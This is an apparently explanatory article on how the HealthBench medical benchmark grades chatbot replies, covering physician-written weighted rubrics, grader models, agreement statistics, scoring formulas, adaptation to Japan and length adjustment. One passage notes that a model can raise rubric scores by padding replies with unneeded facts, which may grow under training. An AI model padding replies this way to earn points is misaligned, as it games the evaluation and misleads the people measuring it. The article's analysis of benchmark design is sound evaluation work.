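# HealthBench and expert-written rubrics: how health conversations are graded, and what carries over to law and finance

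## What HealthBench measures and the terms needed to follow it

HealthBench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, for language models that answer questions about health. OpenAI published it in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each ending with a message from the user. The model being tested writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a list of statements for each conversation, and a second language model decides whether each statement is true of the reply.

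In one of these conversations, the user is worried about an unresponsive neighbour. *Hulu-Med* (2025), a paper about a medical AI model, reprints several of the physicians' statements for it. A good reply begins by advising the user to call the emergency services, and also mentions finding a defibrillator in case the neighbour has no pulse or is not breathing. Another statement describes a bad reply, which sends the user to look for clues to what happened. A note beside it explains that the user should call 911 and watch over the neighbour, and can look for clues after the ambulance crew arrives. The medicine is basic, and the difficulty lies in putting the right advice first and leaving out advice that would draw the user away from the neighbour.

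### Exams, reference texts and votes

Before HealthBench, the usual medical test for a language model was an exam. The best known, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a survey by Berger, Khanna and colleagues (2025), reports that Google's 2023 medical model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on it. In September 2026, a model by the company OpenEvidence got the first perfect score, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Once the best model gets full marks, an exam can no longer show which of two strong models is better. When HealthBench came out, Ethan Goh, a physician who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, was already calling such exams saturated, in a post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with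 release of HealthBench*.

Multiple-choice questions have a more serious fault than their score ceiling. They supply the relevant facts and list the right answer among the options, and a person typing into a chatbot does neither. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that skill at exam-style diagnosis poorly predicts how a model handles open-ended, ambiguous mental health requests that unfold over several messages.

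Another way to grade free text is to measure how closely a reply resembles a reference answer that an expert has written or approved, often by counting shared words. Counting words can give a wrong reply a higher score than a correct one, because a single word can determine whether medical advice is right. In an example from *HandsOnAid* (2026), which describes an offline first-aid assistant, the user has pressed on a bleeding forearm for ten minutes and the bleeding has not slowed. The reference answer is to apply a tourniquet 5 to 7 centimetres above the wound, and not over a joint. If a reply said "below" instead of "above", thirteen of the fourteen words would still match, but the advice would be wrong. A correct reply that was worded differently might match on only four or five.

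In a preference vote, a reader sees two replies and picks the better one, so no reference answer is needed. Berger and colleagues report that clinicians who compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with physicians' answers often preferred the model's on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and low likelihood of harm. But a vote only ranks the replies. If both replies to the user with the unresponsive neighbour fail to mention calling an ambulance, one of them still wins. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes human preferences as often coarser and noisier than scores from a list of explicit criteria. The paper promotes a tool for writing such lists, so it is not neutral, though its criticism about coarseness applies to any vote between two options.

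### Rubrics and the model that applies them

A rubric is the list of criteria a grader uses to mark one answer. Each criterion is a statement about the answer that is either met or not met, and it carries points, called its weight. In HealthBench, weights run from −10 to +10, with negative points for faults. Tkachenko and colleagues write a rubric as a set of pairs (c, w), a criterion and its weight, and the grader marks each criterion 1 if met and 0 if not. The answer's score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

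Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that runs on the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, gives a teaching example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The rubric awards 7 points for instructions on safe monitoring, 6 for addressing the fear of needles, 5 for explaining why a doctor would prescribe insulin and 4 for telling her to settle the dose with her healthcare provider. It deducts 8 points if the reply invents clinical information and 2 if the explanation is too technical. Unlike a preference vote, this scoring lets someone who disagrees with the result identify which part they disagree with. They might think that addressing the fear of needles deserves more than 6 points, or that the reply did not really address it.

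The grader model is the language model that decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI's setup uses GPT-4.1, and Flathers and colleagues reprint its instructions. The grader receives the conversation, including the new reply, and one criterion. It returns a short explanation and either true (met) or false (not met), then starts afresh with the next criterion. A reply loses points for meeting a negative criterion. If the criterion is "is overly verbose" and the reply is concise, the correct verdict is "not met", and the reply loses no points.

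Terms vary between papers. Tkachenko and colleagues call the grader model a verifier, while Flathers and colleagues call it a judge. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) uses "rubric" for a single criterion with its points, so a count of "rubrics" in one paper may be a count of criteria in another.

Most HealthBench criteria are task-specific, meaning a physician wrote them for only one conversation. The defibrillator criterion is an example. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which are reused across many conversations because several physicians agreed on them. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

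HealthBench sorts its material by two labels. One is the theme of a conversation, which is the kind of situation it tests. There are seven themes, according to Inspect Evals.

| Theme | What the model has to do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Adapt to local resources and disease patterns | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | Handle ambiguous symptoms and unsettled evidence | 1,071 |
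| Expertise-tailored communication | Pitch the reply to what the user knows | 919 |
| Context seeking | Notice missing information and ask for it | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Recognise an emergency and direct the user to care | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Write clinical notes and do similar structured work | 477 |
| Response depth | Match the amount of detail to the need | 360 |

The axis of a criterion is the quality it tests. Completeness accounts for 39% of criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication quality for 8%, and following the user's instructions for 4%. So HealthBench mostly tests whether a reply is complete and accurate. None of its themes is a medical specialty, so a hospital can't use these labels to find out how a model does in cardiology, for example.

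### Two measures of agreement

A grader model is useful only if its verdicts are close to those physicians would give. The percentage of verdicts on which they agree can be a very misleading measure of this. Suppose physicians judge 100 criteria and find 90 met and 10 not met. Grader A marks all 100 as met. Grader B correctly marks 85 of the 90 met criteria and 5 of the 10 unmet ones. Both graders agree with the physicians on 90 of the 100 criteria, but Grader A identifies none of the unmet ones.

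Macro F1 shows the difference between the graders because it weights both labels equally. The F1 score for a label is twice the number of cases in which the grader and the physicians both chose it, divided by the number of times the grader chose it plus the number of times the physicians did. Grader B scores 2 × 85 / (90 + 90) = 0.94 on "met" and 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.50 on "not met". Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, which is 0.72 for Grader B. Grader A scores 0.95 on "met" and zero on "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.47.

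Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Grader B and the physicians each choose "met" 90% of the time. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Grader B's kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. For Grader A, chance agreement is 90%, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is zero.

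| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tests how chatbots affect their users. The majority of its experts agreed with the grader model in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, and kappa was 0.667, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. If the experts and the grader had each given one particular label 90% of the time, 83.3% agreement would have produced a kappa of only about 0.07. Flathers and colleagues did not use kappa to measure agreement among their clinicians because one label dominated, which lowers kappa even when raters are careful. A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how unevenly the labels were distributed.

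### The HealthBench family

HealthBench is now the name of several tests. The full set has 5,000 conversations. HealthBench Hard is a selection of 1,000 difficult ones, and HealthBench Consensus grades 3,671 conversations on the 34 consensus criteria alone. A separate set tests the graders. Its 60,896 examples pair fixed replies and criteria with physicians' verdicts, and the graders' scores are reported as macro F1. HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, it covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The abstract of *HealthBench Professional* says that physicians wrote the conversations and that three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric. In each of its 525 cases, the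 model must again write the next reply. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, includes HealthBench Professional but leaves out the original HealthBench because it no longer separated current models well. The newest test is MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts and released on September 23, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents it as a remedy for evaluations that had looked mainly at emergencies. Flathers and colleagues, not OpenAI, created HealthBench-Psych by selecting 610 of the original conversations that concern mental health.

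### Five answer structures

How well a rubric can grade a reply depends on the question's answer structure, meaning what makes an answer correct and how many different answers can be correct. Five structures cover most questions people ask professionals.

The simplest kind of answer to grade is a single value that can be computed. For example, a course of three tablets a day for ten days is 30 tablets, and checking that doesn't require a physician.

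An accepted standard determines how long someone should cool a burn, and nobody can work out the answer from the question alone. The reference answer in *HandsOnAid* is 20 minutes, which follows the Australian and New Zealand resuscitation guidelines. Whoever writes the criterion has to know which standard applies and keep up with its revisions, which can make a previously correct reply out of date.

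HealthBench's context-seeking theme tests how a model responds when the answer depends on facts the user has not given, a skill that a multiple-choice exam can hardly test. For example, a user might ask, "Can I take ibuprofen with my other tablets?" The answer depends on facts such as what the other tablets are and whether the user has had a stomach ulcer. A flat yes would be a bad reply even if it happened to be true for this user. A good reply asks for the missing facts or says which ones would change the answer.

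Suppose a parent asks how to tell a seven-year-old that her grandfather is dying. Two experienced paediatricians could write quite different replies, and both could be good. If one of them is the reference answer, a grader who treats every departure from it as a mistake will wrongly mark down the other. A defensible alternative is an answer that differs from the reference but rests on sound reasons, and it should not lose points for being different. An answer can still be wrong, and few clinicians would defend telling the child that her grandfather has gone on a long journey.

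Last, some answers can't be checked until later. If someone asks in October, "Will my knee be strong enough to ski in February?", nobody knows yet. A careful estimate may turn out wrong, and a confident yes may turn out right by luck. At the time of the reply, a grader can judge only whether the estimate fits the available evidence and whether the reply is candid about the uncertainty.

Most professional questions mix these structures. The woman who is afraid of insulin needs arithmetic to work out how long a pen will last at her dose. Guidelines settle which blood sugar reading counts as too low. Whether an insulin pump would suit her depends on things she has not mentioned, and even with all the facts, she and her doctor might reasonably choose differently. It will take years to find out whether the treatment protects her kidneys. A homeowner who asks an adviser about paying off a mortgage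 early faces a similar mix. The interest saved can be calculated, tax law settles part of the answer, and the rest depends on her other debts, her appetite for risk and future interest rates. A rubric can grade the parts of such a question separately, with one criterion for the calculation and another for the question the model should have asked, provided its author notices which structure each part has.

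## How physicians wrote the criteria, and on what authority

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals. An even split would give each physician about 19 conversations and 185 criteria. The group averaged about four physicians per country, so few countries can have had many members who knew the local hospitals, medicines and guidelines.

OpenAI created the conversations through synthetic generation, in which a language model writes the text, and human adversarial testing, in which people look for messages that lead a model to answer badly, Fierce Healthcare reports. They did not come from patients' chat histories, so they expose nobody's medical history, and the designers can include as many emergencies as they need. But a model's average score then depends on the mix of topics the designers chose. Emergency referrals make up about 10% of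 HealthBench and global health about 22%, and these shares don't measure how often people ask chatbots about those topics.

Writing a criterion takes several decisions, and only some of them are medical. Suppose a user writes that her father came back from Ghana ten days ago and now has a fever. A physician might award 9 points if the reply recommends a malaria test the same day and 4 points if it asks whether he took preventive tablets, and deduct 8 if it suggests waiting a few days. The first criterion rests on the medical claim that a fever after such a trip needs urgent testing, which a travel medicine guideline would confirm. The guideline would not settle whether a reply that says "see a doctor today" without naming malaria should earn the 9 points, whether the question about tablets belongs in the rubric when the father needs the test either way, or why that question is worth 4 points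 and not 2. The physician has to decide these by judgment, and the decisions change the score.

### Criteria for one conversation and criteria for many

A task-specific criterion can check whether the reply mentions the detail that matters in one conversation, such as a defibrillator for the unresponsive neighbour or malaria for the father with a fever. A criterion general enough to fit both could check only whether the reply sends the user to urgent care, so a reply that did this but blamed the father's fever on jet lag would still pass.

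Criteria this specific each come up only once, so when a model leaves out the defibrillator, the result can't show whether it often omits equipment or did so only this time. A criterion written by one physician also reflects that physician's preferences. One may want every reply about a medicine to list its side effects, while another thinks a long list frightens people out of taking it. Unless a colleague reviews the rubric, the model's score depends partly on which physician wrote it.

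A consensus criterion tests the same behaviour in many conversations, so a model's failure rate on it is informative. Several physicians had to agree on each of the 34 criteria, so one physician's habits are less likely to shape them, and Inspect Evals describes the consensus version of the test as less noisy. That version is also narrower, because it leaves out 1,329 of the 5,000 conversations and 34 statements can't cover much of medicine. Physicians also find it easiest to agree on broad statements. Most would accept "recommends emergency care when it is needed", but they might well disagree about which patients need it.

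The Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* uses both types of criteria in every case. Its physicians chose some from a bank of 73 shared criteria, on topics such as safety and communication, and wrote the rest for the individual case. Simple cases got more shared criteria and complex cases got more specific ones. Across the 2,500 cases, about 42% of the criteria are unique to one case, and many of these specify a drug and dose or a laboratory threshold. Every case has exactly 30 criteria. In a pilot, most cases needed between 28 and 32, and shorter lists missed core content while longer ones included minor details. HealthBench's rubrics vary in length, with a median of 11 criteria, so one criterion can count for much more in one conversation than in another.

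*ClinConsensus* also has more checks on individual authors than a single-author rubric. A second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of those that remained after an initial screening. The physicians drew on the case, guidelines and local practice to write the specific criteria, but they gave every criterion the same weight. Forgetting a follow-up date therefore lowers a model's score as much as missing a dangerous drug interaction, and the paper acknowledges that its criteria don't capture how serious an error is.

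### More authors per rubric

HealthBench Professional addresses the single-author problem by having at least three physicians work on each rubric. This takes a lot of specialists' time, which may be one reason the benchmark is so much smaller than the original HealthBench. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who created it, also had physicians in the relevant specialty answer every case, with no time limit and with access to the web. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4, still scored higher than these physicians.

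Physicians also score low on other benchmarks whose criteria physicians wrote. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13 out of 1 on the original HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians answered 285 cases and a separate group graded the answers, which met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria, or 34%. That low figure may partly reflect who took part and which cases were used. Most of the physicians in the pool that wrote and graded the answers were residents, who are still in specialist training, and the benchmark had already dropped cases on which language models did well.

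Still, part of the explanation is probably that someone writing a rubric lists everything a good reply could usefully contain, while a physician answering a patient picks the two or three points that matter most. Because HealthBench has more criteria for completeness than for anything else, a short answer loses many points even if it is entirely correct. The criteria therefore get their authority from what physicians say a thorough reply should include, which is more than they usually write themselves.

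In its announcement of MentalHealthBench, OpenAI criticised earlier evaluations for measuring success with broad, predefined criteria, which is also the main weakness of consensus criteria. The few available figures on the benchmark's size come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a news brief labelled as written by an AI model. It reports 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, 5,262 weighted criteria, and experts from 22 countries. The users include teenagers, adults and carers, in situations ranging from everyday difficulties to emergencies. If the figures are right, each conversation has only about four criteria on average. Several experts can check a short rubric more quickly, but each criterion then has a large effect on the score, and a good reply has fewer ways to earn credit for something the rubric's writers did not foresee.

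### Opinion or guidelines

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now include HealthBench results in the documents they publish about their models. Flathers and colleagues note that this has made HealthBench one of the most widely used tests of how models handle mental health, although OpenAI did not design it for that purpose. If a criterion is wrong, it may distort how several companies measure their models.

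Mutisya and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench's criteria rest on physicians' opinion rather than on guidelines or graded evidence. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a panel, usually from a medical society or health agency, draws up after reviewing the research. Many panels also grade the evidence, stating how certain they are that a treatment works. Medicine adopted these practices because even experienced experts often disagreed with one another and with the results of trials. The example record that Inspect Evals prints supports the objection. Each criterion has its text, its points and some labels, but no field for a source, so a reader who doubts a criterion can't look up what it rests on.

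Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, make a similar complaint, calling hand-written rubrics subjective and hard to produce in large numbers. They instead use software to write criteria based on a guideline. The published sample covers the most common type of lung cancer and starts from the guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. The software gathers the guideline and related evidence into a fixed collection. It organises this collection both as a tree that follows the document's headings and as a network of linked medical concepts, then generates questions from both.

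An AI agent writes the rubric for each question. It first restates the question in a standard form used in evidence reviews, which names the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome of interest. It then searches the collection, writes a full answer and breaks that answer into criteria, each with a citation. Positive criteria have three levels, from what a reply must include to what would be nice to have, and negative criteria are sorted by how much harm the error could do. The sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, or about 18 per question. In a validation exercise, the results matched clinicians' judgment 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

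The citations are an improvement because anyone can check a criterion against the passage it came from, and when the guideline changes, the maintainers can find the criteria that need updating. But relying on guidelines limits what a benchmark can test. Of the 92 questions, 68 call for facts or explanations, such as how soon to rescan a lung nodule of a given size. Only seven require a judgment where the evidence is sparse or conflicting, and the software discards invented cases that its collection doesn't at least partly support. A third of HealthBench's conversations test how a model responds under uncertainty or whether it asks for missing information. A guideline is little help with missing information because it recommends a treatment for a patient whose scan results and medical history are known, and a chatbot user may have mentioned neither.

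The method of Chen and colleagues also requires judgment. A guideline may recommend a scan every six months without specifying whether a reply that omits the interval is incomplete or dangerous. In *GAPS*, the agent decides. A physician's decision may be idiosyncratic, but she has seen patients and can be asked for her reasons. *InclusionMed*, the index of medical benchmarks, excludes benchmarks generated entirely by AI because its creators want scoring criteria to have a sound medical or professional basis. A fully automated benchmark would have trouble meeting that rule, even if it cited a source for every criterion.

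Guidelines also differ by year and country. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) generates criteria from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. A language model compares an older US edition with the current one, or the US edition with the international one, and the differences it finds become the basis for test cases. These cases can show whether a model gives outdated advice, or gives American advice to someone in another country. Because guidelines differ in these ways, anyone who defends a criterion by citing a guideline has to say which guideline, from which year, and for patients in which country.

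### How many criteria have a guideline behind them

A criterion can agree with a guideline even if its author never consulted one, because physicians learn from guidelines and much of what they would call their own opinion comes from them. One can therefore measure how far the objection applies to HealthBench Professional by counting the criteria that agree with guidelines.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026) report such a count for 1,135 of the benchmark's criteria in an appendix to *Position*. Of these criteria, 150 were not clinical, which leaves 985 to compare with guidelines.

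| Result of the comparison | Criteria | Share of the 985 |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline supports the criterion | 881 | 89% |
| The guideline does not mention it | 67 | 7% |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 | 3% |
| It concerns a gap in the evidence | 9 | 1% |

Kaul and Khurshid assume that at most 3% of the labels are wrong, which is about 30 of the 985 criteria. The main result would hold even if every mistake were in the top row, since guidelines would still support 86% of the clinical criteria. The number of contradictions is much less certain. There are 28, fewer than the number of possible mistakes, so the true number could be close to zero or about twice as high.

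On this evidence, the objection is right about how the physicians worked but mostly wrong about the result, at least for HealthBench Professional. The original HealthBench may do worse, because many of its rubrics had less review and its conversations cover more countries. Even 28 contradictions would matter if they were concentrated in a few topics or carried large weights, because a model would lose points for following the guideline.

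The 67 criteria that guidelines do not mention may still be sound, because guidelines tend to cover common decisions and an experienced specialist knows many useful things that no panel has written down. In these cases, opinion may be the best authority available. A benchmark could label these criteria as opinion so that users could calculate a score with and without them.

The comparison also can't show whether the non-medical decisions in a criterion are right. A guideline can confirm that protein helps people with diabetes feel full, but not that a reply should lose points for leaving this out, or that the penalty should be 5 points. The 89% figure therefore covers only the medical content of the criteria, and isn't the share of points that a model wins or loses for good reasons.

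Kaul and Khurshid themselves don't regard guidelines as the final authority, since they argue that medical AI should learn from and be tested on what happened to real patients. They also argue that if human judgment defines the right answer, it is hard to recognise an answer that is better than any expert's. The same problem applies to guidelines. A model can outscore individual physicians by covering more of the rubric, as ChatGPT for Clinicians did, but it loses points if it is right about something that everyone who wrote the rubric got wrong.

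### Criteria that do not fit the country

The most detailed evidence on how criteria depend on place comes from Japan. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 translate all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese and then answer them. A second copy of GPT-4.1 graded the Japanese replies against the original English criteria. The model scored 0.446 overall, compared with 0.479 in English. Of the seven themes, global health dropped the most, from 0.398 to 0.338.

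In one example, a person who has just learned that they have type 2 diabetes asks what to eat. The model's reply recommended lean meat, fish, tofu and natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans. The criterion was about eating more protein to feel full, and listed foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The grader marked it as not met, noting that the reply left out several of the listed foods and didn't recommend extra protein as a way to stay full. The objection about fullness is fair, but the one about missing foods penalises the reply for naming foods that a Japanese reader is likely to have at home.

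To find out how common such mismatches were, Hisada and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the conversations and criteria by whether they would work in Japan. The model classified 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of the criteria. The paper concludes that the remaining criteria need changes or are unusable.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The counts for criteria are 1,956 usable, 2,855 in need of adjustment and 189 unusable. They add up to 5,000, the number of conversations in HealthBench, so the model seems to have given one label to each conversation's whole rubric rather than to each criterion. If so, the finding is that 61% of rubrics contain something that doesn't fit Japan, and a single criterion may be enough to put a rubric in that group. If every rubric had 11 criteria and the unsuitable ones were scattered at random, 8% of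 criteria would need changing for 61% of rubrics to contain at least one. The real share could be higher, but these labels can't establish it.

The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Machine translation may have distorted the conversations, and each reply was graded only once. No Japanese physician checked the translations, the grades or the labels. The drop in score could come from unsuitable criteria, poor translation or weaker performance by the model in Japanese, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

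The lack of a physician in the study matters most in the paper's most alarming example. A user with psoriasis can't afford to return to the clinic, and a criterion concerns how long someone may use clobetasol, a strong steroid, on the scalp without supervision. Gemini labeled the criterion inappropriate for Japan because clobetasol requires a prescription there. The United States also requires one, so the physician who wrote the criterion may have assumed that the user already had some clobetasol. A Japanese dermatologist could say whether the advice would be dangerous for such a patient.

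The same lead author then repeated the work with Japanese physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations between chatbots and patients or other members of the public. GPT-5.5 translated the material, searched Japanese sources and proposed changes with citations. For each criterion, a specialist then chose the plain translation or the proposed version, or rewrote or deleted the criterion. Two other physicians reviewed the results without knowing where each version had come from, and the authors, who included physicians, settled the remaining disputes. The final set has 1,022 criteria.

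Some changes were simple substitutions, such as replacing an emergency number with 119 and American blood pressure categories with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension. Others required a new criterion. In one conversation about a cough syrup, a criterion deducted points for a particular statement about its ingredients. That statement was true of the Japanese product, so if a translator had changed only the medicine's name, a model would have wrongly lost points for making it.

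To measure the effect, Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on the adapted version and on a plain machine translation. The two versions ranked the models similarly (Kendall's tau was 0.817), with about 14 of the 153 pairs of models changing places. Individual verdicts were less stable, with 17.7% flipping between versions among the criteria whose wording had changed. Repeating the grading flipped 7.3% by itself, so the adaptation accounts for roughly ten percentage points. Adapting the negative criteria to Japan also cut false penalties on them by 7.1 points.

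The effect of a foreign criterion therefore depends on how someone uses the benchmark. A company choosing between two models could learn nearly as much from the translation. A team that used the individual verdicts to find its model's errors in Japan, or trained a model to earn the points, would be misled more often. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to include conversations needing different amounts of revision, so these percentages should not be applied to all of HealthBench.

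The physicians' edits also bear on who should write criteria. The specialists accepted GPT-5.5's proposal for 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. The two reviewers then approved 94% without changes. They objected to 5% of the model's proposals and 14% of the plain translations that the specialists had kept. Only five criteria still contained a foreign assumption. Most objections concerned medical accuracy, unclear wording, the weights, or how a criterion was built, for example if it combined two requirements.

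Approval rates may be high partly because it is easier to accept a plausible sentence than to notice what it leaves out. Hisada and colleagues knew that a draft can influence the person checking it, so they hid the origin of each version from the reviewers. This prevents reviewers from trusting a specialist's wording over a machine's, but it doesn't show what the same physicians would have written if they had started with only the conversation, as someone writing an original rubric does.

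## How weighted criteria become a score

Once the grader model has judged every criterion in a rubric, the scoring program divides the points the reply earned, penalties included, by the positive points available:

score of one reply = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

A model's overall score is the mean of these scores over all conversations. If the mean falls below 0 or above 1, the program sets it to the nearer limit, which is called clipping. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions that adopted this scoring, gives the full formula. It clips only at 0, but the result is the same because no reply can earn more than the sum of the positive points.

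In the rubric for the woman who is afraid of insulin, the positive weights of 5, 7, 6 and 4 add up to 22, and the two faults carry −8 and −2. Suppose a reply ignores her fear of needles, which loses it the 6 points, and invents a blood test result, which subtracts 8, but does everything else well. It earns 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, and 8/22 is 0.36. Without the invented result, it would have scored 16/22, or 0.73. Some of the labels that Inspect Evals gives this teaching example, such as a "safety" axis and a "diabetes" theme, do not exist in the real data.

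Here an 8-point penalty lowers the score by 0.36, but in a rubric with 100 positive points it would lower it by only 0.08. A physician who assigns −8 to a fault therefore doesn't know how much it will lower the score until the rubric is complete.

A single reply can also score below zero. If a reply to this woman met both negative criteria and none of the positive ones, it would score −10/22, or −0.45. The program keeps negative scores when it calculates the mean, so a harmful reply lowers the overall score more than an empty one, which scores 0. For example, scores of 0.80 and −0.40 have a mean of 0.20, but the mean would be 0.40 if the program raised negative scores to 0 before averaging. The program instead raises the mean itself to 0 if it is negative, which affects only very weak models. Two models with means of −0.05 and −0.30 would both get a published score of 0.

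Averaging over conversations gives each conversation the same influence, whether its rubric has 20 points or 100. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, instead divide all the points a model earned across their test by all the points available. The test's 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines make up 21% of its items but carry only 8.3% of the points. Every model got at least 97% of these questions right, so giving each item equal weight, as HealthBench does with conversations, would probably have raised all the overall scores.

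Published scores usually come with a margin of error calculated by bootstrapping. A program draws a new set of conversations at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean. It does this 1,000 times and reports how widely the means vary. On the 610 mental health conversations that Flathers and colleagues selected, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.627 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.624, each with a margin of about 0.02 either way, so the test doesn't establish which model is better. The margin accounts for chance in which conversations are in the test, but not for variation in a model's replies to the same question.

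### Faults and virtues

A physician can often word the same requirement as a penalty or a reward, and the choice affects the score. For example, "invents clinical information" with −8 points and "does not invent clinical information" with +8 points both require honesty. With the positive wording, the insulin rubric has 30 positive points. The reply that ignored the fear of needles and invented a test result earns 16 of them, so the same reply scores 0.53 instead of 0.36.

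Akyürek and colleagues warn that adding negative criteria, or turning positive ones into negative ones, mechanically lowers average scores. They offer an alternative called min-normalised scoring, which measures how far a reply is above the worst possible result for its rubric. If P is the total of the positive weights and N is the total of the penalties without their minus signs, then:

min-normalised score = (points earned + N) / (P + N)

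For the insulin rubric, P is 22 and N is 10. The reply that earned 8 points scores 18/32, or 0.56. With the positive wording, P is 30, N is 2 and the reply earns 16 points, so its score is again 18/32.

| Reply | Standard score, fault worth −8 | Standard score, virtue worth +8 | Min-normalised, either wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ignores the fear of needles | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
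| Ignores the fear and invents a result | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Empty | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The bottom row shows the drawback of this consistency. An empty reply gets 0.31 because it commits no faults, and it would get 0.50 under a rubric with as many penalty points as positive points. A min-normalised score of 0.50 might therefore come from a fairly good reply on one benchmark and a useless one on another.

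Min-normalised scoring can also change which of two models ranks higher. It shrinks the gap between the scores of two replies to the same question, though it never changes which reply scores higher. In the insulin example, the gap shrinks to 22/32 of its former size. The more penalties a rubric has, the more the gap shrinks, so conversations with many possible faults, which may well be those where safety matters most, have less influence on the overall result.

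Akyürek and colleagues use the standard formula for their overall scores. They use the normalised one to compare categories of criteria, such as accuracy and the handling of uncertainty, because in some questions all the criteria in a category are negative and the standard formula has no positive points to divide by. They also ask their experts to write each criterion to check for the presence of something, good or bad, rather than its absence. This makes the wording more consistent within their benchmark, but criteria in other benchmarks may be worded differently.

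Neither formula makes scores from different benchmarks comparable. If a model scores 0.60 on a medical test and 0.45 on a legal one, the difference may come from the model's knowledge, the difficulty of the questions or the number of penalties in the rubrics. Comparing models on the same test with the same formula avoids this problem.

### Adjusting for length

A long reply has more chances to meet positive criteria than a short one, so a model can gain points by adding correct facts that the user doesn't need. This matters more when a model is trained on rubric scores, because its replies can grow longer during training. A rubric can include a penalty for wordiness, as the insulin rubric does for technical detail, but its author has to anticipate the problem and give the penalty enough weight.

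OpenAI now corrects for length after grading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a linear adjustment, which leaves a reply of 2,000 characters unchanged, lowers the score of a longer one and raises the score of a shorter one:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The constant c differs between the versions of HealthBench.

| Test | c per character | Cost of 1,000 extra characters, in points out of 100 |
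|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 0.0000294 | 2.9 |
| HealthBench | 0.0000598 | 6.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.0000784 | 7.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.000004 | 0.4 |

OpenAI estimated these constants by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much the score rose with length. The length penalty is probably so low on HealthBench Consensus because recent models already meet about 95% of its criteria, so a longer reply can add little. On HealthBench Hard, they miss most of the available points, so a longer reply is more likely to earn some of them.

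If the insulin reply that scored 0.36 were 3,000 characters long, HealthBench's length adjustment would lower its score to 0.30. If it were 1,000 characters long, the adjustment would raise its score to 0.42. That difference of 0.12 is more than the 0.09 that a 2-point criterion is worth in this rubric.

The length adjustment can change how large an improvement appears. On HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 out of 100 before adjustment, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 50.9. Adjustment raised the scores to 55.0 and 51.4 and widened the lead from 1.2 points to 3.6, so two thirds of the improvement OpenAI reported came from shorter replies. On HealthBench Professional, the newer model's replies averaged 2,894 characters and adjustment lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0, though it still led by more than 15 points. OpenAI publishes the adjusted score, the unadjusted score and the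 average length together, so readers can check the effect of the adjustment. A comparison with another company's model is misleading if only one of the scores is adjusted.

Rewarding brevity is fair, since a shorter reply gives a worried user less to read, but the right size of the reward is hard to determine. The slope of the line combines the padding and the useful text that a model adds when it writes more. An adjustment based on that slope therefore also penalizes a reply that is long for good reasons, such as one that explains several treatment options to a clinician who asked for all of them.

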